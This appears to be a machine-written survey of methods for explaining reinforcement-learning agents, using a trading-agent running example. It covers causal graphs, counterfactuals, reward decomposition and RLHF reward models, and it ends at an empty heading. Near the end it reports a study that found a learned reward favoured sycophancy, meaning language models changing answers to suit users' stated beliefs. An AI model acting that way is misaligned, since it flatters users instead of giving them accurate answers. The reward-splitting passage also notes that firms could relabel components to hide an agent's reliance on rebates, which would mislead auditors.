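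Saulières considers the hand-drawn graph the method's shortcoming. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the arrows from data, although someone still has to specify the variables. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, also let experts choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type in a war game. For each pair of variables, they fit a model that predicts how the second changes, given the first and all the others. They draw an arrow from the first to the second if raising the first shifts the prediction in the same direction in at least 97.5% of samples from the model.

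The resulting graphs predicted the agent's behaviour in the war game with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. The test excluded cases where the graph had no arrow leading to the action. Eight experienced players also answered questions about what would happen next, and got 8 of 8 right with the graphs and 4 of 8 with SHAP scores and a view of earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. One question was which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graphs show exactly that kind of dependency.

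Some arrows also depended on the threshold, and both arrows between the player's heavy and ranged units disappeared under a stricter one. One expert had needed help to understand the loop they formed. The method assumes that the chosen variables include everything that affects both ends of an arrow. In a market, unrecorded news can raise both imbalance and price, and the graph would then show an arrow from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning.

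### What if the state had been different?

Asking what would have happened if the agent had held means changing the action while keeping the state the same. This differs from asking what would have made the agent hold, where the state changes and the policy chooses the action. The earlier formula for the gap between buying and holding applies to the second question. With volatility at its present level, the gap is −0.6 + 1.4i, which is zero at i = 0.43, so the agent would have held if imbalance had risen above its ordinary level by less than 43% of its actual rise. The formula gives the point at which the agent's choice changes, but not whether holding there would have been profitable.

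When an agent has dozens of inputs, software has to search for such a state. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) collects four search methods in a library called EARL. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network to turn a state in which the agent takes one action into a similar state in which it takes another. The other three are versions of RACCER, which uses a simulator to look for states that the agent could reach in few steps, by actions its policy is likely to take, and without depending much on luck. One version searches a tree of action sequences. RACCER-Advance evolves possible futures from the present state, and RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and changes the past.

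Rewind might show that the trading agent would be holding now if it had bought two steps ago, because its inventory would already be full. This combines both kinds of question, because a different past action leads to a different present state, which changes the present decision.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five rental stations, using 100 states where the choice of action mattered most.

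| Method | Plausible states | Inputs changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 1 millisecond |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL is fast only after more than half a day of training. Some of its states are also impossible, such as a station with more bicycles than it can store. The RACCER methods avoid impossible states because they visit only states that the simulator can produce. But the agent has 38 inputs, so even the tree search changes about 12 of them, and a reader can't tell which of the 12 mattered. The test also accepted any change of action, so moving six bicycles instead of seven would count as a success.

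Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users. An earlier paper, *RACCER* (2023), reports a study of 153 people in which those who saw RACCER's counterfactual states predicted agents' actions with 76% accuracy. The other group saw states from GANterfactual-RL, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of counterfactual is better than none.

### Actions the agent rarely takes

A contrastive explanation needs good predictions for the action the agent rejected, but the agent usually has the least data on that action. The taxi problem was small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to check their predictions against exact answers. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest errors in a predicted probability, averaged over ten runs, were up to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and up to 0.78 for actions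 it did not choose, which is enough to make a near-certain event look unlikely.

The proof that the predictions converge assumes that the data contain every action in every state infinitely often. A simulated taxi can try actions at random, but a live trading agent that always buys when imbalance is high never records what happens if it holds instead. Its examples of holding come from quieter markets, so a network trained on them may predict that the price would stay flat if the agent held at high imbalance, only because holding and flat prices occurred together in the data.

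Comparing the predicted profits with the Q-value is a partial check. If the predicted profits after holding add up to 0.3 and the Q-value is 1.0, at least one of the two is wrong. If they match, both could still be wrong, because they may be based on the same few examples.

### What would have happened that day

Suppose the agent bought and the price rose. Temporal policy decomposition can estimate what would happen on average if the agent held in such a state, but a client may ask what would have happened that afternoon if it had held. This is a counterfactual in the strict sense, because it changes only the action and keeps that afternoon's random events the same.

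Data alone may not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Suppose a trading agent buys and the price rises, and that the price rises half the time after buying and half the time after holding. If the same news decides the price in both cases, the price would also have risen if the agent had held. If separate chance events decide it, the probability that it would have risen is 50%. If the price rises after one action exactly when it would have fallen after the other, the probability is zero. The trading records would be the same in all three cases.

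*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore calculates a range of probabilities that covers every causal model compatible with the data, and widens it to allow for estimation from a limited sample. Without further assumptions, the range often runs from 0 to 1, as it does here. The paper narrows it by assuming, among other things, that an outcome that did occur cannot become less likely in the counterfactual. The method can then search for the fewest changes of action that would have improved the result under all the remaining models.

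### Other traders would have reacted

The usual way to test an alternative trade is to replay recorded prices and pretend the agent acted differently. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes two effects that a trade has on a market. The direct impact is that the trade uses up orders waiting in the book, and a replay can imitate this. The indirect impact is that other traders change their behaviour in response, which a replay cannot reproduce because the recorded orders are fixed.

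In the trading example, suppose the agent bought, and 0.3 of the 0.9 price jump happened because other traders saw the order and followed it. A replay of holding would credit the agent's existing unit with the full 0.9, though the price would have risen by only 0.6, so holding would look better than it would have been. If the agent had held and we replayed a purchase, the replay would understate the return from buying because it would leave out the price move that the purchase would have caused.

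*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of an action's effect passes through later decisions. In a simulated case of sepsis, a clinician follows an AI's advice and the treatment fails. A different choice at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. How the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards accounts for 45.6% of that effect, and the change in the patient's condition accounts for the rest. A replay that held everyone's later decisions fixed would misjudge an effect like this. The same problem would arise in a market, which has far more decision-makers.

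The error is small if the agent's trades are small. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests a trading algorithm on recorded futures data and describes the replay assumption as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading volume and strained at 6.9%.

For larger trades, we need to model what the price would have been without the trade, because nobody observes it. Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, model orders as random arrivals whose rates depend on the state of the book. They subject the market with the trade and the market without it to the same random events, and let only the rates differ. Since the record doesn't reveal all of those events, the method gives a distribution of possible prices, whose accuracy depends on the model.

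Simulated traders can react to an agent's trades, but may do so wrongly. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted series of 100 purchases or sales into five neural networks that generate order-book activity. A plain replay of the record showed no impact. The neural simulators responded, but for AMD shares they overstated the impact by a factor of 4 to 17. In real markets, the price reverses a third to a half of its move after the trading stops. In four of the five AMD simulations, it kept moving in the same direction, and in the fifth it reversed only in a market that was already drifting heavily. An explanation based on such a simulator would exaggerate the cost of a large purchase and could make holding look better than it was.

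Nigmatulin and colleagues consider these simulators unsuitable for training agents that execute large orders. The problem is easier when every participant is a program that researchers can rerun. In simulated pricing games, for example, they can force one agent to deviate and let its rivals respond.

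## Which part of the reward made the action worth taking?

The predictions in the previous section showed when the trading agent expected to make money, but they combined everything it would earn and pay into one profit figure. Reward decomposition learns a separate Q-value for each component of the reward: the price gain, rebate, fee and risk penalty.

### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first split rewards to make learning easier. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function. The subagents send their Q-values for every action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

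van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much a split can help. Their agent collected fruit on a grid with ten possible fruit locations, and each location had its own component. The value of one fruit depends mainly on where the agent is and whether that fruit is still there, so each component is much simpler to learn than the total. The agent learned faster than a standard agent with the same network, and a version for Ms. Pac-Man scored above human level.

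*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used the same mathematics to explain decisions, replacing the subagents with types of reward that mean something to a person. Programmers often know these types already, because writing the reward function requires them to think about each way of earning or losing reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) then introduced a learning rule that gives correct values for each type and extended the definition of a short explanation.

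Both the reward and the Q-value are sums over the components c:

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Q_c(s,a) is the expected return from reward component c alone if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The component Q-values sum to the total Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

The trading agent's reward has four components, and its Q-values might split as follows:

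| Action | Price | Rebate | Fee | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 5.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −4.2 | 1.8 |
| Hold | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sell | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.7 |

In this version of the example, an agent that holds does not expect to trade again, so it expects no fees or rebates. An agent that sells expects to pay more fees later to rebuild its position.

### Why every component needs the same next action

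Juozapaitis and colleagues call their learning rule decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. After each step, it finds the action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value in the next state s′, and then updates every component using that action:

Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) − Q_c(s,a) ]

Adding up these updates over all the components gives the ordinary Q-learning update, because the rewards r_c add up to r and the values Q_c(s′,a⁺) add up to the highest total value in the next state. Splitting the reward therefore doesn't change what a table-based agent learns to do.

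The van Seijen agent can learn by running Q-learning separately on each component, with max Q_c(s′,·) in place of Q_c(s′,a⁺). This is simpler, but the resulting values are inconsistent with each other. Suppose the next state has the Q-values in the table. The highest price and rebate values come from buying, the highest fee value from holding and the highest risk value from selling. These maxima sum to 5.0 + 1.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 6.3, but no single action has a total value above 1.8. Each component's value is correct only if the agent will act to maximise that component from then on, and it can't do this for all four at once.

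This error can stop an agent from doing anything useful. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a state in which an agent can pursue one goal, pursue another or stay put, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. Going to either goal has a value of 1. Staying put has a value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each component's value includes reaching its own goal on the next step. The agent therefore stays put on every step. Laroche and colleagues point out that adding randomness to the agent's choices doesn't solve the problem, since staying put has a higher value than going to either goal.

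Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same failure in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. When the agent with independent components stood directly below a treasure chest, it walked into the wall beside it until the episode ran out of time. Judging by its Q-values, it did this because taking the treasure would end the episode, while walking into the wall seemed to leave time to collect both the treasure and some gold. Agents that updated all the components with the same next action learned the best policy, and their component values were almost identical to the exact ones.

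Russell and Zimdars had already found that learning each component separately with Q-learning gives poor overall behaviour. They recommended Sarsa, which updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next. All the components then refer to the same behaviour, but this includes the random actions the agent takes to explore during training. If a trading agent sometimes bought at random while learning, its risk values would include penalties for purchases it never makes after training.

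*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in a strategy game built for a user study. The trained agent appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option, yet the component for damage to friendly units was often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies. The researchers traced this to Sarsa and called it paranoia. It is a serious fault in an explanation because a reader would think the agent expected to do harm that its final policy avoids.

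Another consistent choice is to value every component as if all future actions were random. The van Seijen agent did best on the fruit task with these values, but Laroche and colleagues found that such agents are too cautious near danger, because random moves could easily run into it. The values also explain the agent's choices poorly, since they describe the future of an agent that acts at random.

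For drQ, Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component converges to its true value under the best policy. The proof covers Q-values stored in a table and, like the usual proof for Q-learning, requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Ties between actions complicate the result. If buying and holding had equal totals in some later state, the agent could do either without affecting its return, but buying would mean more price gain and more risk, so the components in earlier states would depend on how the agent breaks the tie.

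Neural networks have no such guarantee, and errors in two components can cancel in the total. Some errors are easy to spot, however, because a component has the wrong sign. In a lunar-landing task, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. The training algorithm had produced small positive values early on, and later updates had amplified them. For the trading agent, a positive fee value or a negative rebate value would also be a mistake, and it might not show in the total.

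### Comparing two actions

To explain why the agent bought instead of holding, we subtract the components of holding from those of buying. Erwig and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation, or RDX:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, buy) − Q_c(s, hold)

| | Price | Rebate | Fee | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy − hold | +3.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |

Buying is better on price and rebate, worse on fee and risk, and better overall by 0.8. This gap is small compared with the differences that make it up, but the totals of 1.8 and 1.0 don't show this.

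An RDX shows only where two actions differ. If a lander is equally likely to crash whichever engine it fires, the crash component has a difference of zero, even though a crash would be the worst possible result. Readers therefore need the Q-values of both actions as well as the difference, particularly to see what the agent has at stake.

The same comparison can show when each part of the reward arrives. Ruggeri and colleagues extend reward decomposition by predicting each component separately for every future step. For the trading agent, the rebate might arrive immediately and the price gain one step later, with the risk penalty spread over the whole time the agent owns the unit.

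We can also attribute each difference to the inputs that produced it. Anderson and colleagues made a separate saliency map for each reward component of their game-playing agent. With a linear attribution method, the scores for the components add up to the score for the whole gap. Volatility's score of −0.5 in the earlier example might consist of +0.3 through the price component and −0.8 through the risk component. A trader would then know that volatility counted against the purchase because of the inventory penalty, not because the agent expected the price to fall.

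### Minimal sufficient explanations

An RDX with four components is easy to read, but some rewards have ten or more. Erwig and colleagues therefore defined a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. We find it as follows:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. For buying instead of holding, this total disadvantage is d = 0.5 + 3.2 = 3.7.
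2. Sort the positive differences from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up in that order until the sum exceeds d.

Price alone gives 3.0, which is less than 3.7. Price and rebate together give 4.5, so both belong in the explanation. Taking the largest differences first always gives the smallest possible set, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum.

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this set MSX⁺ and add a matching set of disadvantages, MSX⁻, to show why a smaller set of advantages would not be enough. They first calculate the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one:

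v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, over the components in MSX⁺

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v. Here v = 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0. The size of the risk difference is 3.2, which exceeds 3.0 without adding the fee, so MSX⁻ contains only risk. The complete explanation is that the agent bought because the expected price gain and rebate outweighed the disadvantages, and it needed both because the extra risk was greater than either alone.

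The explanation changes if we compare buying with selling. The differences are then +5.0 for price, +1.5 for rebate, +1.0 for fee and −4.0 for risk, which add up to 3.5. Price alone outweighs the risk, so the MSX no longer includes the rebate. The rebate helps explain why the agent bought instead of holding, but we don't need it to explain why the agent didn't sell.

Erwig and colleagues measured the length of these explanations for an agent that collects fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. The reward had nine types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state, the agent preferred moving right to moving up. Moving right had four disadvantages that added up to 0.20, and its three largest advantages added up to 0.22, so the MSX consisted of those three advantages. When they compared all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, a single reward type was enough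 to explain the preference in the vast majority of cases. However, the fruit were all worth the same, and explanations may be longer when a reward has a few large components that favor opposite actions.

An agent may make the same choice even without one of the advantages in the MSX. Suppose an action has three advantages of 2 each and one disadvantage of 3. Any two of the advantages outweigh the disadvantage, so the MSX contains only two of them. If we remove one of those two, the remaining advantages still add up to 4 and the agent makes the same choice. MSX⁻ shows only that every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed if we ignore the advantages outside it. The trading example has no advantages outside MSX⁺, so both are needed. Without the rebate, buying would be 0.7 worse than holding.

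A small change in one value can also add a reason to the MSX or remove one. If the extra risk were 2.4 instead of 3.2, the disadvantages would add up to 2.9 and price alone would outweigh them. The rebate would then drop out of the MSX, although it would still contribute 1.5. A firm that wants to know how much its agent depends on rebates should therefore use the RDX.

### The same agent with a different explanation

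The main weakness of reward decomposition is that many different splits describe the same agent. Suppose we add any term f to one component of the reward and subtract it from another:

R′_price = R_price + f

R′_risk = R_risk − f

The total reward at every step is unchanged, so the Q-values and the policy are too. But the price component of each Q-value changes by F(s,a), the expected discounted sum of f after taking action a in state s, and the risk component changes by −F(s,a). The difference between buying and holding therefore changes by F(s, buy) − F(s, hold) in the price component and by the opposite amount in the risk component.

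For example, a designer might prefer to report price gains after a charge for volatility and move that charge out of the risk penalty. If the charge is worth −3.0 after buying and −0.5 after holding, the explanation changes as follows:

| Buy − hold | Price | Rebate | Fee | Risk | Total | MSX⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | +3.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | Price and rebate |
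| Charge moved to price | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 | Rebate |
| Rebate moved to price | +4.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | Price |

With the charge moved, the rebate alone outweighs the disadvantages, and the agent appears to buy mainly to earn rebates. The last row counts the rebate as a discount on the purchase price, which is also reasonable accounting, and the agent then appears to buy only because of the price. All three explanations are correct under their own definitions, and the agent makes the same trades in each. A firm could therefore hide its agent's dependence on rebates by changing the definitions and leaving the agent as it is.

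The van Seijen paper, which splits rewards to speed up learning, notes that there are infinitely many possible splits and recommends one in which each component depends on few inputs. That rule is good for making learning easier, but it doesn't make the components meaningful. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, give two examples of useless splits. One divides the reward equally among all the components, and the other puts the whole reward in one component and zero in the rest. An equal split of the trading reward would give every component a difference of +0.2, so none would show a disadvantage.

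Grimm and Singh propose splitting the reward so that an agent can collect each component without collecting the others. Their algorithm scores a split by how much of each component an agent collects when pursuing it, minus how much it collects of the others. On a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner, the algorithm assigned each corner its own component when splitting the reward into four, and divided the grid in half when splitting it into two.

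This criterion makes sense for separate objects in different places, but it suits a trading agent poorly because the price gain and the inventory risk both come from owning the asset, so the agent can't earn one without taking on the other. The algorithm also divides each step's reward into shares of the same sign, so it can't represent a gain of 3.0 and a penalty of 2.5 on the same step. Even when the algorithm finds a clear split, someone still has to name the parts.

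A language model, rather than a person, can choose how to split the reward. In *TalkToAgent*, the model reads the program that calculates the reward, identifies components that seem meaningful and rewrites the program to return them separately. This is convenient when nobody recorded the components before training, but another model might group the same terms differently.

An auditor can limit this freedom by asking the firm to define the components before training and to link them to records wherever possible. Exchanges invoice their members for fees and credit them with rebates, so the auditor can compare these components with the amounts the firm paid and received. The inventory-risk penalty has no such record because it exists only in the reward function, so the auditor has to read the code to see what it includes.

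### Terms that cancel

Moving a term between components changes the RDX only if the term's expected sum differs between the two actions. One common kind of term has the same sum for every action. Designers often add a shaping reward, which gives an agent extra guidance during training, and a potential-based shaping reward has this form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is any function of the state, such as how close a robot is to its goal. If we add up the discounted rewards from state s₀ onwards, nearly everything cancels:

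[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

This assumes that the potential is zero when the episode ends, or that discounting makes the last term negligible. The sum depends only on the current state, so it is the same whether the agent buys or holds. Suppose Φ is 0.4 times the inventory and the agent owns one unit. Moving this term from risk to price lowers the price component from 5.0 to 4.6 for buying and from 2.0 to 1.6 for holding. The difference between the two actions is still 3.0, and the MSX doesn't change either.

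For the same reason, adding a potential-based term to the total reward does not change which policy is best, a result from 1999 that van Seijen and colleagues cite. Any other shaping reward can change the agent's behaviour, and an RDX can help show whether it has.

In the lunar-landing task, the reward included a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, fuel costs and four shaping terms for the craft's angle, speed, distance from the pad and leg contact. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most near the ground, but the MSX there consisted mainly of the shaping terms for speed and distance, as it did at most other decisions. Exactly potential-based terms would have cancelled when the actions were compared, so either these terms were not exactly potential-based or the networks had estimated their values wrongly. Either is useful to know, because the designer wanted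 a safe landing and included the shaping terms only to help the agent learn it.

### Agents with a separate critic

The agents so far choose whichever action has the highest Q-value. Many others are actor-critic agents, in which one network, the actor, chooses the action and another, the critic, estimates its value. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapt this design in three steps:

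1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
2. Train each output on its own component, using the agent's usual update rule.
3. Add up the outputs, with weights if necessary, and use the total to train the actor.

They applied these steps to soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. They treat this bonus as another reward component, so an explanation can show how much of an action's value comes from it.

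The simplest version performed clearly worse than the original, partly because it took the lower of two critics' estimates for each component separately. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Suppose one critic estimates 5.0 for price and −4.4 for risk, a total of 0.6, and the other estimates 4.6 and −3.8, a total of 0.8. Taking the lower value for each component gives 4.6 − 4.4 = 0.2, which is below both totals. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the components from the critic with the lower total. They also used a training method that stops the components' updates to the network's weights from conflicting. With both changes, the agent did slightly better overall than the original across eight simulated control tasks.

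An agent that chooses a quantity has no obvious alternative for an RDX, because there are endless other quantities that it could have chosen. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by how much the direction and size of the next improvement to the action would change without it. Since the total is a sum, this is simply the slope of that component with respect to the action:

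influence of c = size of w_c × ∂Q_c/∂a

Here w_c is the component's weight. Suppose a trading agent chooses an order size x, with a price component of 50 + 3x and a risk component of −2x². The 50 comes from units the agent already owns, so it doesn't affect the decision. At x = 0.5, the slopes are 3 and −2, so price has 60% of the influence and risk has 40%.

With only two components, the measure always gives each one exactly half of the influence at the best action, because their slopes must cancel there. At the best order size here, 0.75, the slopes are 3 and −3. With more components the shares can differ, but a high share still means that a component's value changes steeply with the action, not that it makes the action worthwhile.

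Influence was more useful for diagnosing why an agent was learning badly. A simulated two-legged robot often stood still early in training instead of walking. The penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent predicted that it would hardly move. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01 and then gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made much more progress early in training.

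In the lunar-landing task, the critic's estimate of the reward for a successful landing was wrong just after touchdown. The simulator gave that reward many steps later, and the agent's inputs stayed the same during the wait, so the critic had no information about how much time was left. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving largely fixed the estimate. The fault would have been much harder to find from a single estimate of the total reward.

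In other actor-critic agents, the best-known being proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the critic estimates only the value of the state. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a version of PPO that learns a separate state value and advantage for each reward component and adds up their effects on the actor. Such an agent can show which components made its action better or worse than expected, but it has no Q-values for the actions it didn't take. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore say their approach works best for agents that learn Q-values.

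Separate components also make it easy to see how a decision would change if one of them mattered more. If we multiply the trading agent's risk penalty by 1.25, the difference in risk grows from 3.2 to 4.0 and buying is no better than holding. But this calculation changes only the present decision, because the Q-values are still based on the agent following its old policy afterwards. An agent trained with the larger penalty might also trade differently later. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

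### Agents with several objectives

Multi-objective agents are trained for this kind of change. They keep rewards such as profit and risk separate, and a user can set the weight of each when the agent runs. No single policy is best for every user, so the agent learns a range of trade-offs in which improving on one objective means doing worse on another. The split is less arbitrary here because the user can choose how much to value each component.

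An RDX can explain one decision by such an agent, but not which habits produce its overall balance between objectives. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to identify these habits by leaving them out of the training data. For each set of weights, the method works as follows:

1. Run the agent for 25 episodes, with a random action on 5% of steps.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps.
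3. Use a neural network to turn each segment into a list of numbers, and group similar segments into clusters.
4. Train a smaller policy to imitate the agent from all the segments, and then train another for each cluster with that cluster left out.
5. Compare the return that each policy earns on each objective.

If leaving out a cluster raises one objective and lowers the other, the behaviour in that cluster probably helps to set the balance between them. The method measures this with a score:

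score = | w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂ |

Here w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights, and ΔR₁ and ΔR₂ are the shares of each return lost when the cluster is left out. A gain counts as a negative loss.

The clearest result came from a simulated running robot with equal weights on speed and saving energy. Leaving out one cluster raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for energy by 15%. This fits the recordings, which showed the robot taking short, slow hops in that cluster. Leaving out a cluster of longer strides lowered the return for speed by 29% and raised the return for energy by 11%. The paper's discussion states the result for the short hops backwards, although its table and its description of the recordings agree. The scores for this robot also leave out the user's weights, so they are twice as high as they should be and can't be compared with the scores for the other two robots.

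A behaviour can be important and still have a low score. For example, a four-legged robot had a separate objective for distance along each of two axes, and one cluster contained fast diagonal movement. Leaving out that cluster lowered both returns by about 13 to 14%, but its score was only 0.004 because the balance between the returns hardly changed.

The method also explains the smaller policies rather than the agent itself, a problem it shares with other surrogates. For a swimming robot with equal weights, the agent earned 130 for speed, but the policy trained on all the segments earned only 100. Leaving out one cluster raised this to 126. Rajapakse and colleagues would count that 26-point increase as the effect of the behaviour left out, but it is smaller than the 30-point gap between the agent and the policy imitating it. Training each policy several times would show how much of such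 a change is due to chance, but it would add to the training of a method that already needs a new policy for every cluster.

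## Can the reward be explained when it was learned or is unknown?

Reward decomposition needs a reward that someone wrote as a sum, and some agents don't have one. Developers of language models usually learn the reward from people's judgements, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A market supervisor sees a trading firm's orders but not the reward formula the firm may have written.

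### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the agent is a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is the response. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A network called a reward model then learns to give each response y to a prompt x a number, r(x,y), that predicts these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

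probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people prefer the first response 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Rewards of 12 and 11 would predict the same choices, so the comparisons determine only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

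The reward is a single number, so a fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can score the same for different reasons.

### Rewards built from named scores

One way to explain a learned reward is to build it from scores for named qualities. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, rates responses on five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) instructs an AI judge that more complexity or verbosity is not always better, so adding up these five scores would make a poor reward.

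Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, chose five qualities whose scores they could average: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context. They first trained an ordinary reward model on about 95,000 comparisons and froze it. Two other AI models then rated 18,800 responses on each quality from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted five small linear models, called probes, to predict these ratings from the frozen reward model's internal activity.

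A language model gets its reward after one complete response, so apart from the penalty for moving away from its starting point, a response's Q-value is its reward. We can therefore compare two responses as we compared buying and holding. Suppose response A scores 4.0, 3.0, 4.5, 4.0 and 4.0, and response B scores 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 4.0 and 4.0. Their rewards, the averages of these scores, are 3.9 and 3.7. A loses 0.1 on accuracy and 0.1 on compliance but gains 0.4 on clarity, so clarity alone explains the preference.

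The named scores did not make the reward less accurate. The larger of the two models picked the better response 68.1% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for a single probe trained on the average rating.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used far more scores. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept the 89 that varied in their experiments and used AI rankings of responses to fit a weight for each. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores. Like the written rewards in the previous section, it could have been split in other ways, but the behaviours were defined before the weights were fitted.

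The weights showed that the reward favoured sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user's opinion. Gaebler and colleagues changed the weight on sycophancy to a penalty, and the retrained models' answers depended much less on users' stated beliefs.

### Do the scores measure what their names say?

Wang and colleagues tested their probes by taking 200 good responses and spoiling one quality at a time. An AI model made the edits, and people checked and corrected them.

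| Quality spoiled | Average fall in its own score | Responses whose score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 88.0% |
| Compliance | 0.633 | 95.5% |
| Clarity | 0.929 | 100.0% |
| Coverage | 0.140 | 87.5% |
| Fidelity | 0.174 | 100.0% |

In every case, the score for the spoiled quality fell more than the other four. But spoiling clarity also lowered the compliance score by 0.858, more than the 0.633 drop from spoiling compliance itself. A low compliance score may therefore mean only that the response is hard to read, so Wang and colleagues are too generous in calling the scores causally faithful.

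Some of this overlap may be legitimate, because the definition of compliance includes formatting rules, which a badly organised response can break. Some may also come from the design, because all five probes read the same internal activity from a network trained to predict overall preference. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in its theory that such scores rise and fall with overall preference.

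The ratings used for training may also overlap, because raters often let their opinion of one quality affect their scores for others (the halo effect). *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in AI models that mark essays. On two sets of essays, no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters, so replacing AI ratings with human ones would not necessarily reduce the effect. The measurements varied greatly with the calibration method.

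Named scores can add little when they overlap. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), a study of customer support, four component scores together predicted customers' overall ratings no better than a single overall score did. The scores for the support agent and the outcome closely followed the overall score, while those for the product and the customer's effort were more distinct.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a stricter test, adding a behaviour as well as removing it, to check whether that behaviour explains why one response got a higher reward than another. The reward should rise when the behaviour is added to the lower-scoring response and fall when it is removed from the higher-scoring one. This test works on any reward model, including one without named scores.

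Gaebler and colleagues have the best evidence, because they changed the weights, retrained the models and had a separate AI model judge the new behaviour. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount made answers more conservative, even on topics left out of training, and had little effect on their harmfulness. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made answers more helpful but more harmful. These results support the names of only the few scores whose weights the team changed, out of 89.

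A name also doesn't explain how the network arrived at a score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) makes this objection and builds the reward from features found inside the network instead. This removes the need to rate every quality, but someone then has to work out what each feature means.

### Tracing a response to the comparisons behind it

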